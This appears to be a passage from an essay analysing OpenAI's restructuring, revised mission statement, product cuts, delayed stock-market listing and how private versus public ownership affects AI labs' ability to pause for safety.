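The agreement also lets the foundation's board give up its Class N shares, and so its control. Investors can't force the board to do this, but they made the last restructuring a condition of their investment and could try the same again if OpenAI needed cash badly enough. The foundation would have to give the California Attorney General 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, which is enough time to object but not much to prepare a case.

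### A shorter mission statement

On 17 November 2025, three weeks after the restructuring, Altman signed the nonprofit's tax return for 2024. OpenAI's *Form 990* (2025) gives the mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence, or AI about as capable as people in all areas, "benefits all of humanity". Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, noticed that OpenAI used to speak of AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

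Fortune (2026) linked the change to the nonprofit giving up almost three quarters of its control to investors and employees. That fairly describes its ownership but not its voting power, since the nonprofit still appoints every director.

The removal of "safely" is weak evidence of mission drift. The statement on a tax return doesn't set the company's legal purpose, and the Delaware Department of Justice describes the nonprofit's mission as including the safe development of the technology. OpenAI's charter, its 2018 statement of principles, already used wording close to the new version. The deletion of the claim that OpenAI had no need to make money for anyone is more significant. By the time Altman signed the filing, investors had paid to have the limits on their returns removed, so OpenAI could hardly have kept making that claim, and in that respect the new statement is more accurate than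 the old one.

### The end of the side quests

In March 2026 OpenAI narrowed its products while it was still private. Fidji Simo, who ran its applications business, told staff that they must not miss the moment "because we are distracted by side quests". The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly ditches its "side quests" strategy to focus on coding tools*, summarising a report in the Wall Street Journal, says the company would concentrate on coding and business customers. In 2025 OpenAI had launched or announced the Sora video app, a web browser, shopping inside ChatGPT and a hardware device designed with Jony Ive, formerly Apple's head of design. Altman had compared this approach to betting on a series of start-ups.

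Sora reached the top of Apple's App Store soon after its launch in September 2025, but usage then stopped growing. OpenAI reportedly planned at first to move video generation into ChatGPT. Later in March it announced that it would close Sora and not offer video in ChatGPT either, according to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality*. OpenAI also retreated from handling purchases inside ChatGPT and went back to helping people browse products. The Information had reported this a couple of weeks before Simo's talk became public.

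In *OpenAI Has New Focus (on the IPO)* on om.co, the technology writer Om Malik argued that OpenAI had staged all this for the bankers and funds that would price its shares. He thought the company had deliberately leaked Simo's talk, because the Journal had "reviewed" a transcript, and that it had admitted to chaos to look honest. Axios also thought that unprofitable products would be cut first before a listing, and noted that closing Sora removed copyright and deepfake risks that a prospectus would have to describe.

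But competition alone gave OpenAI plenty of reason to change. According to Malik, Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $19 billion, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025, mostly because of its coding tool. OpenAI's was $25 billion, of which business customers paid only $10 billion. Simo called Anthropic's success a "wake-up call". In December 2025, six months before it filed for a listing, OpenAI had also postponed its advertising and shopping plans for eight weeks, after Google released a strong model (Rogelberg, 2026, *Sam Altman was ‘0%’ excited to be a CEO*).

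Scarce computing power is the other likely cause. OpenAI's managers often moved it between teams at short notice, according to current and former employees. If this was what drove the cuts, projects that used a lot of computing power and earned little should have gone first:

| Project | Computing power needed | Revenue in March 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sora | High | Low | Closed it |
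| Checkout in ChatGPT | Low | Low | Scaled it back |
| Advertising in ChatGPT | Low | Growing from little | Kept testing it |
| Hardware device | Low | None before 2027 | Kept it |
| Coding tools | High | Growing | Expanded them |

The entries for computing power and revenue are rough judgements, since OpenAI doesn't publish figures by product. Computing power explains the end of Sora well. It also helps explain why the hardware device survived, which is harder to understand if OpenAI was mainly trying to improve its accounts for investors, because a device that can't ship before February 2027 would add costs but no sales to the prospectus. But computing power doesn't explain the retreat from checkout, where demands on managers' attention and weak results are more likely reasons.

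Competition and computing power together probably explain which products OpenAI cut, while the coming listing may have influenced when it acted and how prominently it announced the change. By November business customers provided most of OpenAI's revenue, so the new focus changed the company and not only its presentation. This doesn't rule out Malik's explanation, because a listing was still planned. But the episode does show that a private lab can narrow its focus quickly under competition, without activist investors or a quarterly earnings target.

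The cuts seem to have had little effect on the pace of AI development, except perhaps to speed it up. Coding tools help OpenAI's engineers build its next models much more than video generation did.

### Several reasons for one delay

In December 2025 Altman said he was "0%" excited to run a listed company, though he also expected OpenAI to need lots of capital and eventually to exceed the limits on shareholder numbers, Rogelberg reported. Above those limits, US law requires even private companies to publish regular reports. *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reported that OpenAI announced its confidential filing on 8 June 2026. The company said the timing involved a complicated set of trade-offs and that filing gave it the option to list sooner.

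By the end of that month the press was reporting a delay to 2027 for reasons unrelated to safety. Altman had turned down an earlier listing at a lower price and was holding out for a $1 trillion valuation, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*. OpenAI also had SpaceX's example in mind, and markets were volatile, as Ma later noted. SoftBank's shares fell as much as 13% on news of the delay because its investors had bet on an early listing.

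On 11 September Altman told Fortune that, given everything happening with safety, this would be "an ill-advised moment to go public". Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic days earlier, and there was news of AI agents hacking websites. Altman said OpenAI needed to be able to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders". He also said the company had discussed pausing at new levels of capability, and he presented its complicated structure as preparation for such a moment, according to Ma. He said he was happy to do the safety work "as a private company" (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026, *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*).

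Altman's argument is reasonable but incomplete. If a listed OpenAI announced a pause, its shares would fall within minutes, and so would the value of its staff's pay. But a private OpenAI also has shareholders, and several have contracts that give them more influence than someone who buys shares on an exchange would have. The foundation would also keep its powers after a listing. The company's directors would still have to consider only the mission on safety matters, and the safety committee could still stop a release. If those powers work as the attorneys general intended, a listed OpenAI could still pause or stop a release, so if Altman is right that a listing would make such decisions much harder, the foundation's control is weaker than it looks.

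In *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, Garfinkle (2026) accepted that the safety fears were valid but wondered whether they were easier to talk about than present-day problems. She noted that investors had put more than $180 billion into OpenAI and now had to wait longer to get any of it back.

According to *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026), which summarises the Financial Times, OpenAI told investors that month that its annualised revenue would be $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than it had told them a month earlier. A company that has just cut a key figure by more than a quarter is badly placed to publish a prospectus, because shareholders can sue over misleading numbers in it. The price Altman was reportedly holding out for in June is a less convincing explanation for the September decision, because by September OpenAI was already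 seeking private money at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion.

Waiting also had a financial cost, which makes the safety explanation a little more believable. Amazon agreed in February to invest $50 billion, but only $15 billion of it straight away. GeekWire found in regulatory filings that Amazon must buy the remaining $35 billion of shares if OpenAI either reaches an undisclosed milestone or goes ahead with a listing. If OpenAI lists, the money falls due no earlier than five business days after it publishes its prospectus, so June's confidential filing wasn't enough. Unless OpenAI has reached the milestone or Amazon has chosen to pay early, the delay postponed $35 billion, more than three times what the autumn funding round had raised by early November. Altman may have cared enough about safety to accept that, or he may have expected the listing to go badly, and both may well be true.

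Delaying the listing postpones a sale of shares, not the training or release of a model, so it would count as a step towards safety only if OpenAI used the time to slow either one. Anthropic announced a training delay eleven days after it listed, so a lab doesn't have to be private to do that.

### Labs with almost nothing to sell

Other private labs have been under much less commercial pressure than OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, left in May 2024 and started Safe Superintelligence. The company said its business model would insulate its work from short-term commercial pressures, because it would do nothing else until it had built its first product, a safe superintelligence. Investors had still given it about $3 billion by the spring of 2025, at a valuation of $32 billion. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, raised $2 billion for Thinking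 Machines Lab in July 2025, before it had released a product.

These companies show that some private investors will fund years of research with no revenue if they trust the founder enough. Public investors would probably find it harder to value a company with no product, no sales and little to disclose. This fits the model by Ferreira and colleagues, in which private owners can tolerate failure better than public ones.

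But the sums are small by the standards of the largest labs. OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in its latest quarter, according to Landymore, and at that rate $3 billion would last it about three weeks. A lab that wants to train the largest models has to sell products or keep raising money, and investors may not be as patient with sums that large as they were with Sutskever. Even he wasn't sure about the plan. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that his company might release something earlier, partly because people need to see powerful AI to understand it.

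Freedom from investors doesn't make a lab careful either. DeepSeek grew with money from its founder's hedge fund and had little need to please anyone else, yet the Future of Life Institute gave it an F. Safe Superintelligence has made safety its only purpose, but it hasn't had to choose between delaying a finished model and losing revenue from it, so its record is weak evidence about pacing.

### How a listing could help

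Supporters of listing can point first to disclosure. Much of what outsiders know about OpenAI's investor terms comes from its listed investors. SoftBank published its conditions because its shareholders in Tokyo needed to know them, and details of Amazon's deal came out in SEC filings. The terms of the 2024 round reached the public only through leaks. A listed OpenAI would have to publish audited accounts and describe its most important contracts, so outsiders could see how much its partners stood to gain from faster growth.

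Investors also want more disclosure from OpenAI. According to Landymore, their frustration at how little they can see of its finances is one reason the autumn round has gone badly. But disclosure has limits. Amazon's filings omit the milestone that would release its $35 billion, one of the things the public would most like to know. Securities rules don't require a lab to publish its safety tests unless they matter to investors. OpenAI could reveal more about safety in its annual mission report than in a quarterly report, and it doesn't need a listing to publish the mission report.

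A listing would also spread ownership. After the restructuring, Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI and the foundation roughly as much. Someone who buys shares on an exchange gets the same terms as everyone else and can't make a $20 billion investment conditional on a change to the company's structure. Big partners have influenced OpenAI's strategy as well as its finances. According to GeekWire, until October 2025 Microsoft had the right to match any offer to supply OpenAI's computing power, and OpenAI couldn't develop products jointly with other companies. To loosen these terms, OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

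Index funds might have a financial reason to care about safety, because they own a little of almost every listed company. If one lab's model shut down banks or power grids, the funds' losses on other companies could easily exceed their gains on the lab. A venture fund with most of its money in AI has much less reason to worry about that. But index funds rarely oppose managers, and at a company like OpenAI, where the foundation appoints the board, they would have few votes anyway. Chip makers and cloud companies can also still buy large stakes around the time of a listing, as Anthropic's suppliers did.

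The most convincing part of the case is OpenAI's need for cash. *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026), a Reuters report, named two existing backers, SoftBank and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX, as investors in November's first instalment. *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026) cites an adviser who said that none of their wealthy clients wanted to invest and that there had been "lots of arm twisting" of existing investors. Even the full $20 billion would cover only about four and a half months of operating losses at the latest rate. If OpenAI's safety committee wanted to hold back an important model while the company was trying to fill such a round, a handful of investors could respond by withholding their money.

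Anthropic is in a stronger position to accept a costly delay because shareholders cannot ask for the money from its listing back. But a listing gives a company this freedom only if it raises far more than the company needs for the next year or two, and managers may commit the money to new data centres before they need it to cover a delay. A listing also works best for a company that investors already like. OpenAI needs the cash more than Anthropic does, and for the same reasons it would probably have to sell its shares on worse terms.
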